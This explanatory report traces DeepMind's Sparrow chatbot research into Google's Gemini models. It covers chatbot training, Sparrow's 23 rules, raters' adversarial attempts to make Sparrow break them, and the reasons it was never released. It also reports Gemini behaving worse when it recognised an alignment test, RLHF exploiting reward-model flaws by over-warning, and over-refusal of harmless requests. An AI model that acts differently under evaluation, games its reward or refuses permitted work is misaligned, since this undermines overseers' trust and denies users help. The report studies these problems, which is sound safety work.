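# From DeepMind safety research to Gemini production models

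## The organisations, the models and how a chatbot is trained

Google DeepMind is Google's artificial intelligence laboratory and develops the Gemini family of models. Each Gemini model is built around a language model, a program trained on an enormous body of text to continue whatever text it receives. A chatbot is a language model that has been trained further and built into a product, so that people can ask it questions and get usable answers.

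DeepMind worked on making chatbots safe before Google offered one to the public. In September 2022 it described Sparrow, a research chatbot trained to follow a list of written rules, which it never released. Google launched its first public chatbot, Bard, six months later, using a different model from another part of the company. Google later replaced that model with Gemini, and then renamed the chatbot Gemini too. Tracing how much of DeepMind's safety research ended up in the models people use therefore means following it through a merger, several generations of models and a good deal of unpublished work.

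### Two laboratories become one

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google merges its DeepMind and Google Brain AI research groups* (2023), and Hassabis stayed on as chief executive. Google already had its own AI laboratory, Google Brain, a US-based team inside its research division. The Next Web described the two as rival camps within the company.

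Google's products, such as Search, Cloud and the Workspace office software, belong to divisions the company calls Product Areas, which were separate from both laboratories. Some of these divisions, including Google Cloud, have their own procedures for reviewing AI systems before launch.

On 20 April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind and Brain into Google DeepMind, led by Hassabis. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the merger would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI". Alba and Love (2023), reporting for Bloomberg, saw the merger as Google's latest move to keep from falling behind competitors. In a note to staff that Google DeepMind (2023) published the same day, Hassabis promised capable AI built "safely and responsibly", greater speed, simpler decisions and close work with the Product Areas. A vice-president of product joined the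 leadership team.

Google DeepMind's leadership changed again in August 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Hassabis became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and that Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then its chief technology officer, took over daily operations. Kavukcuoglu now oversees Gemini model development, frontier research, the Gemini app and the teams that work with outside developers, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish engineer named to lead Google DeepMind*.

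The merger makes it harder to trace research into products. Before April 2023, a DeepMind technique could reach a Google chatbot only if one organisation adopted it from another. Since then a single unit has published the safety papers and built the commercial models, so the name "Google DeepMind" on a paper is poor evidence that its contents were used in Gemini. The people who wrote it may not have worked on Gemini's training.

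### The models in order

| Date | System | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | LaMDA | Google presents a language model for open-ended conversation |
| September 2022 | Sparrow | DeepMind publishes its safety-trained research chatbot |
| November 2022 | ChatGPT | OpenAI opens its chatbot to the public |
| February–March 2023 | Bard | Google announces a chatbot running on LaMDA, then opens it the following month |
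| May 2023 | Bard on PaLM 2 | Google moves Bard to a newer language model |
| December 2023 | Gemini 1.0 | Google DeepMind launches its first Gemini models, in three sizes |
| February 2024 | Gemini 1.5 | The second generation appears; Google renames Bard "Gemini" the same month |
| December 2024 | Gemini 2.0 | Google begins the third generation |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 | Google introduces models that reason at length before answering |
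| November 2025 | Gemini 3 | Google launches a new flagship generation |
| July 2026 | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Google updates its smaller, cheaper line |
| September 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | Google gives the first Gemini 4 model to selected partners |
| October–November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon | Google fills out the Gemini 4 family |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Live and Live Translate | Google adds models for live conversation and translation |

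The long gap before Gemini 4 was unplanned. Pichai had promised a major model for June 2026, but the expected Gemini 3.5 Pro never came out (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*). When Google launched Gemini 3.6 Flash on 21 July, *Google launches Gemini 3.6 Flash and a Mythos rival* (Constantin, 2026) still listed the larger model as delayed. Argon followed on 30 September. Google first gave it only to a small group of trusted cybersecurity defenders, took part in the US government's voluntary pre-release process, and said wider access would come after more testing.

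That wider access came in October, and Google announced Carbon, its most powerful model, two weeks later, according to 石井 (Ishii, 2026), in *2026年10月版「Google AI Updates」最新AIニュース*, a Japanese summary of the month's announcements. Google announced the next two launches on its blog. Hydrogen, a cheaper model for everyday tasks, launched on 12 November, and *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) called it a "daily driver". Neon, a lower-cost model for complex coding and analysis, followed on 18 November (Kavukcuoglu, *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). The newest models in the family were the two Live models, which had begun to roll out by 3 December, according to *Google launches Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate* (TestingCatalog, 2026).

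### How a chatbot is trained

*Gemini: A Family of Highly Capable Multimodal Models* (Gemini Team, Google, 2023), the technical report on Gemini 1.0, gives the fullest early description of how Google makes such a model. Most developers use the same stages. The example here is one of the team's test prompts, in which a user wants help with a credible-looking landing page for a website, stating that the Earth is flat. The team published only finished responses to this prompt, so the intermediate steps below are illustrations.

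Pre-training comes first and uses by far the most data. Software splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Google trained Gemini 1.0 this way on web documents, books, code, images, audio and video, after filtering out low-quality and harmful material. A model that has only been pre-trained has learned a lot about astronomy and about conspiracy theories, but it doesn't consistently answer people. Given the flat-Earth message, it might produce the page or a second forum post from someone who wants the same thing, since either could plausibly follow such a message on the web.

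Everything after pre-training is called post-training. It begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example responses. For the flat-Earth prompt, the example might be a refusal to present the claim as fact, with an offer to help with an obviously satirical page. Either a human expert writes the example, or another model, called a teacher model, generates it and a person may then revise it. The arithmetic is much the same as in pre-training, and the model still learns to predict the next token, but the text now consists of responses that somebody has chosen.

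Writing model answers is slow, and the Gemini Team found that for many skills people can more easily say which of two responses is better. Google therefore collects several responses to one prompt and asks raters to compare them. Suppose response A is the flat-Earth page as ordered, response B is the one that offers satire instead, and the raters prefer B. A separate model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to give each response a score, *r*. Developers commonly link the scores to the raters' choices with this formula:

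P(raters prefer B to A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(B) − r(A)))

If B scores 2 and A scores 0.5, the formula predicts that raters will choose B about 82% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices. The reward model can then score responses that no human has rated.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses those scores to train the chatbot. The chatbot writes new responses to the prompt, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more probable. Because nobody supplies the right answer at this stage, the chatbot can find better responses than the examples contained, but it can also exploit mistakes in the reward model. If raters have tended to reward caution, for instance, the chatbot may learn to add too many warnings to every answer. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score when the chatbot moves too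 far from its SFT version. The Gemini Team also described a loop in which reinforcement learning exposes the reward model's limits and new ratings then improve it.

How much RLHF adds will vary with the task. In one comparison, the team gave raters responses about images from two versions of the mid-sized Gemini Pro, one trained with SFT alone and the other with SFT and RLHF. On a scale from −1.5 to 1.5, where zero means no preference, raters preferred the version with RLHF by 0.223, plus or minus 0.06.

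Safety fine-tuning applies the same methods to a narrower set of prompts, those likely to draw a harmful response from a model without this training. The team gave the flat-Earth prompt as an example of its effect. An earlier version of Bard, running on PaLM 2, wrote the requested page and included a wall of ice around the disc. The newer Gemini called the project ethically questionable, pointed the user to NASA, and advised clear disclaimers if the page was meant as satire.

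The Gemini Team labelled the second response "safer and more helpful", though the user who wanted a landing page might not have found it more helpful. Distinguishing justified refusals from over-refusals, which are refusals of harmless requests, is a recurring difficulty in this work. Google had changed both the underlying pre-trained model and the safety training between the two responses, so the comparison shows that behaviour changed but not which change was responsible.

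### The model and the product around it

Both flat-Earth responses came through a product, which contains more than a model. The Gemini Team distinguished the core post-trained models from the system around them, which governs how the models use outside tools such as Google Maps and how the service filters, ranks and delivers responses.

Several parts of that surrounding system can change an answer without changing the weights. System instructions are text that a company places before the conversation, usually hidden from the user, to set the chatbot's manner and limits. A search tool can add current web pages to the model's input before it answers. Filters are separate programs that can block a prompt or a response. A filter could block a flat-Earth request before the model produced any text, and the user might be unable to tell that from a refusal by the model.

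"Gemini" is also the name of more than one model. For version 1.0, Google post-trained the same pre-trained models in two ways, one for its own chatbot and one for outside developers. Developers who reached the largest model through Google's cloud service got safety filters by default, at thresholds Google Cloud had set. The chatbot had other protections, including extra safety coverage for users under 18. A Google DeepMind team assessed the model's risks, and a central Google team assessed the product before launch. One release can now be used in many products. TestingCatalog listed the Gemini app, Search, Translate and the Meet video-call service among the destinations for the new Live models.

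An outsider who types a dangerous question into the Gemini app is therefore testing the model together with everything built around it. Results from the developer version are closer to the model's own behaviour, although a filter may still affect them.

### Four meanings of "reached a shipped model"

Google DeepMind's safety researchers often speak of "landing" their work in production. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, use the word for both a monitoring tool and changes to Gemini's training, which are very different achievements. A claim that research reached a shipped model can mean any of four things, and each needs different evidence.

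**A component runs in production.** Something the researchers designed operates while people use the model. The clearest example is activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal states to detect, say, a request for help with a cyberattack. Shah and Farquhar belong to Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team, which works on catastrophic risks from future AI systems. They report that the team's interpretability researchers helped put Google's defences against misuse into production. A probe can protect users without any change to the model's weights, so the relevant evidence is a statement that the component is live, ideally with details of what it does when triggered.

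When a research method is used in training, it affects the model's weights, but nobody can easily identify its effect there afterwards, so the evidence has to come from the people who ran the training. The Gemini Team wrote that part of the safety training data for Gemini 1.0 came from a recipe "loosely inspired" by Constitutional AI, a technique in which a model revises responses according to written principles. This documents a loose link to research from Anthropic, a competitor, rather than from DeepMind.

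Shah and Farquhar's team ran alignment evaluations, which look for harmful tendencies, on Gemini. They found that it could behave worse when it recognised a test, because it treated the exercise as a measure of strategic skill. Such a result may delay a launch or lead developers to revisit the training data, but it doesn't change the model users get unless somebody acts on it. Some tests are deliberately set up to limit how much their results can influence training. For Gemini 1.0, a group outside the development team ran a set of safety tests on data that it kept from the developers, and passed on only general findings.

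Sparrow had written rules, and Gemini has a written safety policy that lists content Google's models should not produce, but no known record shows that one led to the other. Several laboratories were working on the same problem in the same years and reading one another's papers, so two teams could easily have arrived at similar lists separately. Sparrow's rules may still have influenced Gemini's policy, since people carry ideas from one project to the next without writing them down. The resemblance is a reason to look for a record of the connection, which is a guess until one is found.

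## The Sparrow experiment

DeepMind announced Sparrow on 22 September 2022, and its *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022) described the system as a research model and proof of concept. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher on the project, described it the same way in VentureBeat's *Why DeepMind isn’t deploying its new AI chatbot*.

Training a chatbot on human judgements works only if raters notice what is wrong with an answer. Raters looking for "harmful" responses in general may never think of bad investment advice, and those who know little about the International Space Station can't tell a true answer about its crew from an invented one. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) tried to fix both problems by asking raters about one narrow rule at a time and showing them evidence from the web beside the chatbot's factual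 claims.

The team limited its work to conversations in which a user wants information, because success and harm are easier to define there than in small talk. It also hoped that dialogue with a machine could one day help people supervise systems whose behaviour is too complex to judge unaided. Demis Hassabis and Koray Kavukcuoglu, who would later run Google DeepMind, co-authored the paper.

### A language model with a script

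Sparrow began as Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion weights that had only been pre-trained. To make it converse, the researchers wrote a prompt that Chinchilla received before the user's first message. According to *Google's Rule-Respecting Chatbot*, in the newsletter The Batch, the prompt contained a description of what the agent does, an instruction to be "respectful, polite, and inclusive", a note that it can use Google, and an example conversation. Chinchilla then continued the transcript in the same style, with its weights unchanged.

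This prompted version of Chinchilla was the baseline for the later comparisons. The researchers revised its prompt as they saw how the model behaved, so Sparrow was compared with something better than a raw language model.

Search also worked through the transcript, which had turns for search queries and search results as well as for the user and the agent. On a query turn, the model wrote a query. Ordinary software sent it to Google and pasted an extract of the result into the transcript, up to 500 characters according to The Batch. The model then wrote its answer with the extract as context. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for the tallest building in the EU. The model searches for those words, receives a passage from a Wikipedia list, and answers that it is the Varso Tower in Warsaw, at 310 metres. The user sees the answer with the passage and its source underneath.

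### Twenty-three rules

Glaese and colleagues wanted a chatbot that was helpful, correct and harmless, and split those goals into 23 rules. The helpfulness rules required the agent to answer the question, stay on topic and avoid repeating itself. The correctness rules covered false statements that raters might otherwise let pass, such as claims to have a body or to have acted in the physical world. They also banned financial advice, with an exception for general questions about investment.

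The harm rules banned threats, insults, stereotypes and microaggressions (small slights against a group). They also banned what the researchers called self-anthropomorphism, which included claiming to have feelings, preferences, opinions or religious beliefs. When asked in a sample conversation whether it would like to go to space, Sparrow replied that it was a computer program and couldn't go anywhere.

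The researchers based the harm rules on published classifications of the harms language models can cause rather than on failures they had seen, because the baseline rarely produced harmful language unless somebody provoked it. They then looked for conversations in which the model broke the rules. An in-house legal expert advised on the rules about legal, medical and financial advice.

Each rule had to be short and make sense on its own, since a rater might see it for the first time at the start of a task. The team chose a representative set of rules to test the method, rather than a complete list, and wrote that the set would need substantial expansion and refinement before any real-world use.

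### What the raters did

The raters, paid participants recruited in the UK, worked on two main tasks.

In the preference task, a rater read an unfinished conversation with several possible continuations and picked the best. The conversation then continued from the chosen response. A model also wrote the user's lines, and raters chose among those the same way. When a response came with evidence, the rater also judged whether the response was plausible and whether the evidence supported it.

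In the adversarial task, each rater received one rule and tried to make the chatbot break it. For example, a rater given the rule against financial advice might mention an inheritance and ask what a sensible person would do with it. The same rater then recorded whether the chatbot had followed the rule.

The researchers trained reward models on the judgements from both tasks, used those models to improve the chatbot, and repeated the process with the improved chatbot, so later data came from raters probing a stronger model. They collected less data for some of the more unpleasant rules to spare the raters, and this affected the results.

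DeepMind trained Sparrow using separate human judgements on individual rules. Human feedback and written rules had both been used before. Anthropic had trained an assistant with RLHF, using a single reward model for every kind of feedback. Google's LaMDA team had collected ratings on individual rules but had not used them rule by rule to reduce violations.

### Turning judgements into a reward

The researchers used the preference choices to train reward models of the kind described earlier. They called these Elo models, after the chess rating system, which also uses the difference between two scores to predict a result.

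DeepMind used the adversarial conversations to train a rule reward model. The model took a conversation and the text of one rule, and estimated whether the chatbot had broken that rule. Because the rule was part of the input, one model could cover every rule on the list.

Reinforcement learning then started from a version of Chinchilla already trained with SFT. The model was trained on conversations from several sources. Some opened with questions from ELI5, a dataset of requests for simple explanations, some came from raters' chats with earlier versions, and some were generated by Sparrow writing both sides. The team also used a language model to produce hostile questions, and found that adding them helped beyond using the rule model alone.

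Leaving out scaling and the extra checks on particular kinds of turn, the reward for a response was a sum:

reward = preference score + rule score

The rule score falls as the rule model predicts more violations. Suppose a user asks whether to move all their savings into gold. Response A tells them to go ahead. Response B explains how gold prices behave and suggests talking to an adviser. All the numbers here are invented:

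| | Preference score | Rule score | Reward | Expected reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 1.2 | −1.5 | −0.3 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| Response B | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | +0.6 |

The last two columns come from the training algorithm, advantage actor-critic. The "actor" is the chatbot, and the "critic" is a second model that estimates, from the conversation so far, how much reward to expect. Subtracting that estimate from the actual reward gives the advantage. Response B did better than expected, so training makes its wording more probable. Training makes the wording of A less probable, even though A scored higher on preference.

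Training also included the usual penalty for diverging from the original model. Without it, the chatbot could have learned to give every user the same high-scoring reply.

Under a sum like this, a response that breaks a rule loses points but can still end up with the higher total. If raters liked confident tips enough to give response A a preference score of 2.5, its total would rise to 1.0 and training would favour it over B. Something similar may have happened in the real experiment. Many of the people who supplied preference data had never done a rule task, and Glaese and colleagues suspected that they sometimes picked rule-breaking responses without realising it.

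Running the chatbot, the critic, the original model and three reward models at once took a lot of memory. The researchers kept 64 of Chinchilla's 80 layers fixed and shared them among the models, training only the top 16 separately.

Each time the finished system answered, Sparrow generated eight candidate responses, four with a web search and four without. The reward models ranked them, and the user saw only the highest-ranked one. This reranking also determined whether an answer came with evidence. It improved quality without further training, but required generating eight responses for every reply.

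### Evidence and accuracy

DeepMind's best-known result is that Sparrow gave a plausible answer supported by its evidence 78% of the time. The figure covers factual questions on which Sparrow did cite something, and raters judged 220 such answers. Glaese and colleagues ran the same test on versions with less training or fewer candidates:

| Version | Cited answers judged plausible and supported | Turns needing evidence where the model cited some |
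|---|---|---|
| Prompted Chinchilla, always searching | 61% | 100% |
| Prompted Chinchilla, choosing when to search | 70% | 70% |
| Prompted Chinchilla, best of 8 | 71% | 88% |
| SFT, choosing when to search | 57% | 84% |
| SFT, best of 8 | 76% | 91% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 2 | 68% | 87% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 8 (Sparrow) | 78% | 84% |

Much of the gain came from reranking. Picking the best of eight took the untrained baseline to 71%, and SFT with reranking reached 76%, which is within the margin of error of Sparrow's score. Multiplying the two columns suggests that roughly 66% of Sparrow's factual turns ended in a well-supported, cited answer, compared with roughly 69% for the SFT version. On this measure, reinforcement learning added little or nothing.

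Across a wider set of conversations that included small talk, Sparrow's choice of whether to show evidence matched the raters' more than 90% of the time. In 7% of cases, raters wanted a source and got none, but about half of those raters no longer wanted one after reading the answer. Some of the remaining cases were medical questions that Sparrow rightly declined to answer.

The score also depended heavily on the questions. The team compared Sparrow with GopherCite, an earlier DeepMind system that answered single questions with quotations, on GopherCite's test set. A version of Sparrow that always searched and ranked four candidate answers gave supported and plausible answers 54% of the time. GopherCite did so 59% of the time, but the difference is too small to mean much with 121 questions. Raters still preferred Sparrow's answers in 63% of direct comparisons.

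A plausible answer backed by a web page can still be false, because the page may be wrong. To measure accuracy directly, some of the paper's authors checked 100 ordinary conversations with Sparrow and 100 with a baseline that couldn't search. They judged 82% of Sparrow's answers true or mostly true, against 63% of the baseline's. Counting only answers judged true, the figures were 63% and 44%. The graders had built the system, but they published the transcripts and their ratings so that others could check them. They also warned that anyone looking for errors would easily find them.

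Raters also trusted Sparrow more, calling it trustworthy or very trustworthy in 69% of conversations, compared with 54% for the baseline. The increase roughly tracked the gain in accuracy, but this test couldn't show whether people trusted the right answers and doubted the wrong ones.

### Preferences and broken rules

In the main preference test, raters compared three continuations of the same conversation. One came from the version under test, one from prompted Chinchilla with a compulsory search, and one from prompted Chinchilla without search. The researchers used three because, with only two, raters might habitually choose the answer with evidence or the one without. The test used 200 opening messages, half ELI5 questions and half taken from raters' own factual conversations.

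Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict in a test like this, because a chatbot that answers every message with "I can't answer that" will never break a harm rule, but nobody will prefer it. Sparrow's full combination of reinforcement learning and eight-way reranking had the best results of any version on both measures, so it hadn't become safer just by refusing more. This result is stronger evidence for reinforcement learning than the citation scores are.

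Raters who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations. DeepMind reported that the original prompted model broke rules roughly three times as often, while *Google's Rule-Respecting Chatbot* gives that model's rate as 20%, about two and a half times Sparrow's. The reduction is large by either figure, but the test covered only the first 18 of the 23 rules and excluded conversations where the rater was unsure.

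The average also hides that training brought no improvement on the rules about stereotypes, microaggressions, insults, medical advice and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues pointed out that they had collected less data for all of these rules. Search made Sparrow more accurate, but it may have made these problems worse, since Sparrow could often find a convincing page to support medical advice or even a stereotype, and the team hadn't blocked web forums.

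The 8% figure is how often paid raters succeeded when they deliberately tried to make Sparrow break one rule in one conversation. The rate of harm in ordinary use would probably be much lower, because most people aren't trying to cause trouble. But a determined attacker who had an 8% chance of success per conversation and made ten independent attempts would succeed at least once about 57% of the time. Members of the public can also reuse attacks that others have shared.

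The raters also lived in one country and wrote in English, and DeepMind acknowledged that other languages and cultures would need further work. The experiment gives good evidence that the method made one chatbot harder to provoke under controlled conditions. It could not show that the chatbot would be safe with millions of users, who would bring languages, subjects and kinds of misuse that no rater had tried.

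### One rule at a time

The researchers separately tested the paper's central idea, which was to ask about specific rules. They collected 1,078 conversations with the prompted baseline, half of them using a second prompt that made the model easier to provoke. Raters tried to make the model break one particular rule in 538 conversations and say anything harmful in the other 540, where the instructions listed the specific harm rules as examples. Other raters then judged the conversations against every rule, with two people making each judgement.

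Raters given a specific rule were better at getting the model to break it than raters given the general instruction. The difference was especially clear for financial advice, which few people seem to think of as a harm even when they are shown a list that includes it.

Asking about specific rules also made raters agree more. On Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance, they scored 0.53 when their answers about the rules were combined into a single verdict, and 0.37 when asked generally whether a response was harmful. Neither figure is high, and even with a precise rule, people often disagreed about whether the chatbot had broken it. This disagreement adds uncertainty to a reward model trained on their answers.

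The specific judgements produced a better automatic detector, too. The team trained a rule-by-rule model and a general safety classifier on the same conversations, and gave both the same job of spotting whether any rule had been broken. They measured the chance that each would rate a randomly chosen bad conversation as worse than a randomly chosen good one, where guessing would score 0.5:

| Training data | Rule-by-rule model | General classifier |
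|---|---|---|
| All | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Half | 0.81 | 0.69 |

The rule-by-rule model, trained on half the data, still beat the general model trained on all of it. Needing less data matters because each extra example means asking somebody to provoke and read abuse. But the rule-by-rule model received each rule as a written instruction, while the general one used a simpler output layer, so some of the advantage may have come from this difference in design rather than from the rules. The test set was also small, at 30% of 538 conversations.

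Specific rules cover only the harms their writers anticipated. At least 19 of 566 conversations aimed at the general rule contained harms that none of the specific harm rules covered, mostly involving misinformation or dangerous information. Glaese and colleagues suggested keeping a general rule alongside the specific ones to identify which rules to write next.

### Bias increased

The rule model judged one conversation at a time, and nothing in Sparrow's reward measured harms that appear only across many answers. The researchers called these distributional harms. For example, a chatbot that never says women make bad scientists follows the rule on stereotypes, but it is still biased if it rarely mentions women when people ask about great scientists.

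DeepMind tested Sparrow and the original model, Chinchilla, for stereotyping on three datasets. The score is positive when a model leans towards stereotypes and negative when it leans against them, and both models scored positive on all three. On Winogender, which tests whether a model links occupations to a gender, The Batch reported a small rise from 0.06 for Chinchilla to 0.10 for Sparrow, on a scale that runs up to 1.

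The effect was larger on BBQ, a set of questions about social groups, many of which deliberately leave out the information needed to answer them. A typical one might describe a 25-year-old and a 75-year-old leaving a phone shop and ask which of them couldn't work the new phone. The correct answer is that there is no way to know. On these questions, Glaese and colleagues found that the bias score rose significantly after reinforcement learning.

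A model shows bias on such a question by naming one of the people instead of saying that it can't tell. The preference reward may have encouraged this, because raters chose the reply that would be most useful to someone who wanted information, and "I don't know" seldom looks like that reply. The rule against stereotypes might have discouraged it, but this was one of the rules on which training brought no improvement.

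## Why Sparrow was never released

Bias was among the first reasons DeepMind gave for not releasing Sparrow. In September 2022 Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on the system, told VentureBeat that DeepMind hadn't deployed it because it had "a lot of biases and flaws of other types". This is the closest known statement to the decision. Irving spoke two months before ChatGPT came out, so he wasn't trying to explain away its success.

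DeepMind's publications from that month support him. Glaese and colleagues wrote that their rules weren't ready for real-world use. In its announcement, DeepMind called the rules preliminary, admitted that Sparrow sometimes made up facts or went off topic, and said that a better set of rules would need input from outside experts and affected groups.

Irving saw a lot of work left to do on Sparrow. He expected it to need many more rules, probably with general ones at the top and detailed ones for particular cases beneath. It would also have to give consistent answers across languages, such as English and Spanish, and he thought DeepMind's researchers shouldn't settle the rules by themselves. He said "We're not close to there" about whether Sparrow might end up in a general assistant like Alexa or in a specialised business product.

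Irving also had a research use for Sparrow, which could succeed without the chatbot ever having users. He had helped develop debate, a proposed way of supervising AI in which two systems argue about an answer and a person judges between them. In AXRP's *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, an interview from July 2022, he said the original design was wrong to keep the person silent until the end, because judges need to ask questions and check that they have understood. He described DeepMind's work on dialogue and on citing evidence as steps towards a better version.

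### The private beta

ChatGPT made a release look more likely. In TIME's *DeepMind's CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He's Urging Caution* (12 January 2023), Demis Hassabis said DeepMind was considering a "private beta" of Sparrow, a trial for a limited group of users, some time in 2023. TIME reported that the delay was to let DeepMind work on features ChatGPT lacked, such as citing sources. "It's right to be cautious on that front," Hassabis said.

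This reason is puzzling because Sparrow could already cite sources. Perhaps Hassabis meant that it didn't do so reliably enough, but he didn't say so, and the explanation is TIME's bracketed paraphrase.

The same article described an internal ethics committee chaired by DeepMind's chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim. Hassabis said that DeepMind's ethics board had discussed whether to publish the research behind Chinchilla, since it could help less careful companies build stronger systems. DeepMind published it, partly because others already knew the finding. The article mentions no ruling on Sparrow, and there is no public record of the committee blocking a release.

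Hassabis said more about his standards for a launch in *Deepmind founder Demis Hassabis* (Fulterer, 2023), an interview published in the Swiss newspaper NZZ on 6 February. He said invented answers didn't matter much in a chatbot meant for entertainment, but asked how many mistakes anyone should tolerate in medical advice. He added that nobody can fully test a system that learns. DeepMind, he said, was still working out what "our product" had to be able to do before it went public, perhaps as a beta. He didn't name Sparrow, and Fulterer understood the product to be Google's answer to ChatGPT. But his concern about medical advice also applied to Sparrow, because training had not made it better at following the rule against giving such advice.

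Google announced Bard, which used LaMDA, that same month, but on 2 March, Axios' *AI leader says field's new territory is promising but risky* (2023) still expected Sparrow to be released more widely that year. Axios credited this to TIME, which had reported only that DeepMind was considering a private trial, so the Axios article is weak evidence that the plan had advanced, though it does suggest that DeepMind hadn't publicly dropped the plan.

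Google merged DeepMind with Brain seven weeks later. The beta never appeared, and there is no known announcement that DeepMind had cancelled it.

### How well the explanations fit

Sparrow's flaws are the best-documented explanation. DeepMind measured and published them and, through Irving, gave them as the reason. Irving gave another example in a June 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. The Sparrow team had a model that was fairly good at avoiding racist statements when it answered factual questions. After the researchers also trained it on poetry, it would readily write viciously racist poems, while its factual answers remained free of racist statements.

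Irving told the story to explain why he distrusts the assumption that good behaviour in one area will carry over to another, not to explain the decision about release. He was also recalling events from about four years earlier. Still, the story suggests a practical obstacle to release. Members of the public would have asked for poems, jokes and stories on the first day, not just factual answers, and the safety training might not have worked on those requests.

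Every chatbot released in those months had flaws, so flaws can't be the whole explanation. Companies differed in how many they would accept, and Google seems to have set a high standard. According to TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026), a summary of an interview with Hassabis's biographer, Google had working prototypes in 2022 but feared that invented answers would damage its reputation as a source of reliable information. Hindustan Times' *Google built ChatGPT-style chatbot before OpenAI, didn't release it because* (2026) quoted Jeff Dean, who had led Google Brain, as saying that Google's own early chatbot didn't always get things right by the standards of search and had some safety issues. Neither account is specifically about Sparrow.

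DeepMind's position inside Google made a launch less likely from the start. The Decoder's *Google may use Deepmind's Sparrow as ChatGPT competitor*, written after the TIME interview, found the proposed beta notable because DeepMind had mainly done research, and Google had put the resulting technology into its own products. Huxiu's *哈萨比斯退场，前LLM时代最后一幕* (2026), a Chinese essay on Hassabis's retreat from daily management, described the earlier arrangement between the two companies, in which scientists chose the problems, Google paid, and products could wait. This explains why not releasing Sparrow was the default in 2022, but not why the beta that Hassabis was considering in January 2023 never happened.

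Thibault Sottiaux, a former DeepMind engineer who now leads work on OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, made the stronger claim that Google wouldn't let DeepMind release a chatbot at all. According to Jay's *赛博义父Tibo爆料：谷歌早一年就做出了ChatGPT，硬是没敢发！* (2026), Sottiaux wrote on X that DeepMind had something very like ChatGPT a year before OpenAI released it. The system was first called LMChat and later had another code name. He said Google was too nervous to launch it and had barred DeepMind from releasing products that might disrupt Google's business. IT之家's *谷歌曾比ChatGPT早一年做出AI聊天机器人？* (2026) carried the same account and named competition with Google Search as the worry.

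If LMChat became Sparrow, Sottiaux has given a commercial reason for not releasing it that DeepMind never gave. The dates fit, since LMChat would have existed about ten months before the Sparrow paper, but neither report connects the two. Sottiaux also said LMChat was the early chatbot Dean had talked about in an old interview, which is confusing because Dean ran Brain, not DeepMind. Sottiaux was recalling the rule years later, while working for a competitor, and no document setting it out has become public.

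In 2023, however, Ibrahim told TIME that DeepMind operated "with a lot of freedom" and had never had to resolve a clash with Alphabet's leadership over its ethical limits. But she was talking about ethics reviews, and a laboratory that was free to refuse unethical work could still need permission to sell anything.

Outsiders had suspected a commercial motive well before Sottiaux's posts. The Decoder found Google's stated safety concerns credible but thought the "innovator's dilemma" might matter more, in which an established company hesitates to sell a new product that could replace a very profitable one. Google earns money from ads on search results pages, and a chatbot that answered questions directly would need another source of income. When Axios raised the suspicion that Google had held its chatbots back to protect search, Hassabis replied that "it's about being responsible". The safety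 and commercial motives are hard to separate because a chatbot that invented facts would have threatened both users and the reputation of Google Search.

There is much less evidence that running costs prevented Sparrow's release. Sparrow generated and ranked eight candidates for every reply, which would have cost several times as much as generating one. But nobody from DeepMind is known to have given cost as a reason, and DeepMind could have kept costs down by limiting a trial to invited users, or by generating fewer candidates and accepting somewhat worse answers.

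Computing power did matter to what came next. Fortune (2026) quoted Hassabis as saying that even Google didn't have enough of it for two separate efforts to build the most advanced models, which he gave as a reason for combining DeepMind and Brain. *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*, the Spectator's review of Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, attributed the change of direction to Sundar Pichai, who responded to ChatGPT by demanding that DeepMind turn to building the large language model that became Gemini.

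Gemini is therefore a good explanation for the missing beta, but it is an inference, because nobody involved has said publicly that DeepMind dropped Sparrow to make way for Gemini. By the spring of 2023 Google had a public chatbot, and Gemini was a higher priority for the people and computers that might have turned Sparrow into a second one. Sparrow also ran on a model from early 2022 that Google's newer models were overtaking. AI Book Review, also discussing Mallaby's biography, grouped Sparrow with Bard as early responses to ChatGPT that "were shelved or off-target", but DeepMind had published Sparrow before ChatGPT was released.

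Gemini came too late to be the reason DeepMind held Sparrow back in 2022. The dates suggest two reasons at different times. DeepMind first held Sparrow back because it was an unfinished research system with known faults, and by the time a release seemed worth considering, Google had begun to organise its work around other models. It is unclear how much the wish to protect Google's search business contributed to the first decision.

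### Whether caution was a mistake

The Algorithmic Bridge's *DeepMind's Sparrow vs OpenAI's ChatGPT*, written shortly after the TIME interview, argued that DeepMind had wasted a lead. Sparrow came first and could search the web, which ChatGPT couldn't do, yet hardly anyone outside the field had heard of it, because most people care about AI they can use. By holding Sparrow back, the newsletter argued, DeepMind had let OpenAI gain popularity and investor interest that might have gone to DeepMind.

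The point about investors is less convincing, since DeepMind already had Google's money. DeepMind's loss of influence was more serious. Millions of people formed their idea of a chatbot from ChatGPT, which showed no sources. If they had used Sparrow first, they might now expect a quoted passage beside each factual claim, though there is no way to test this.

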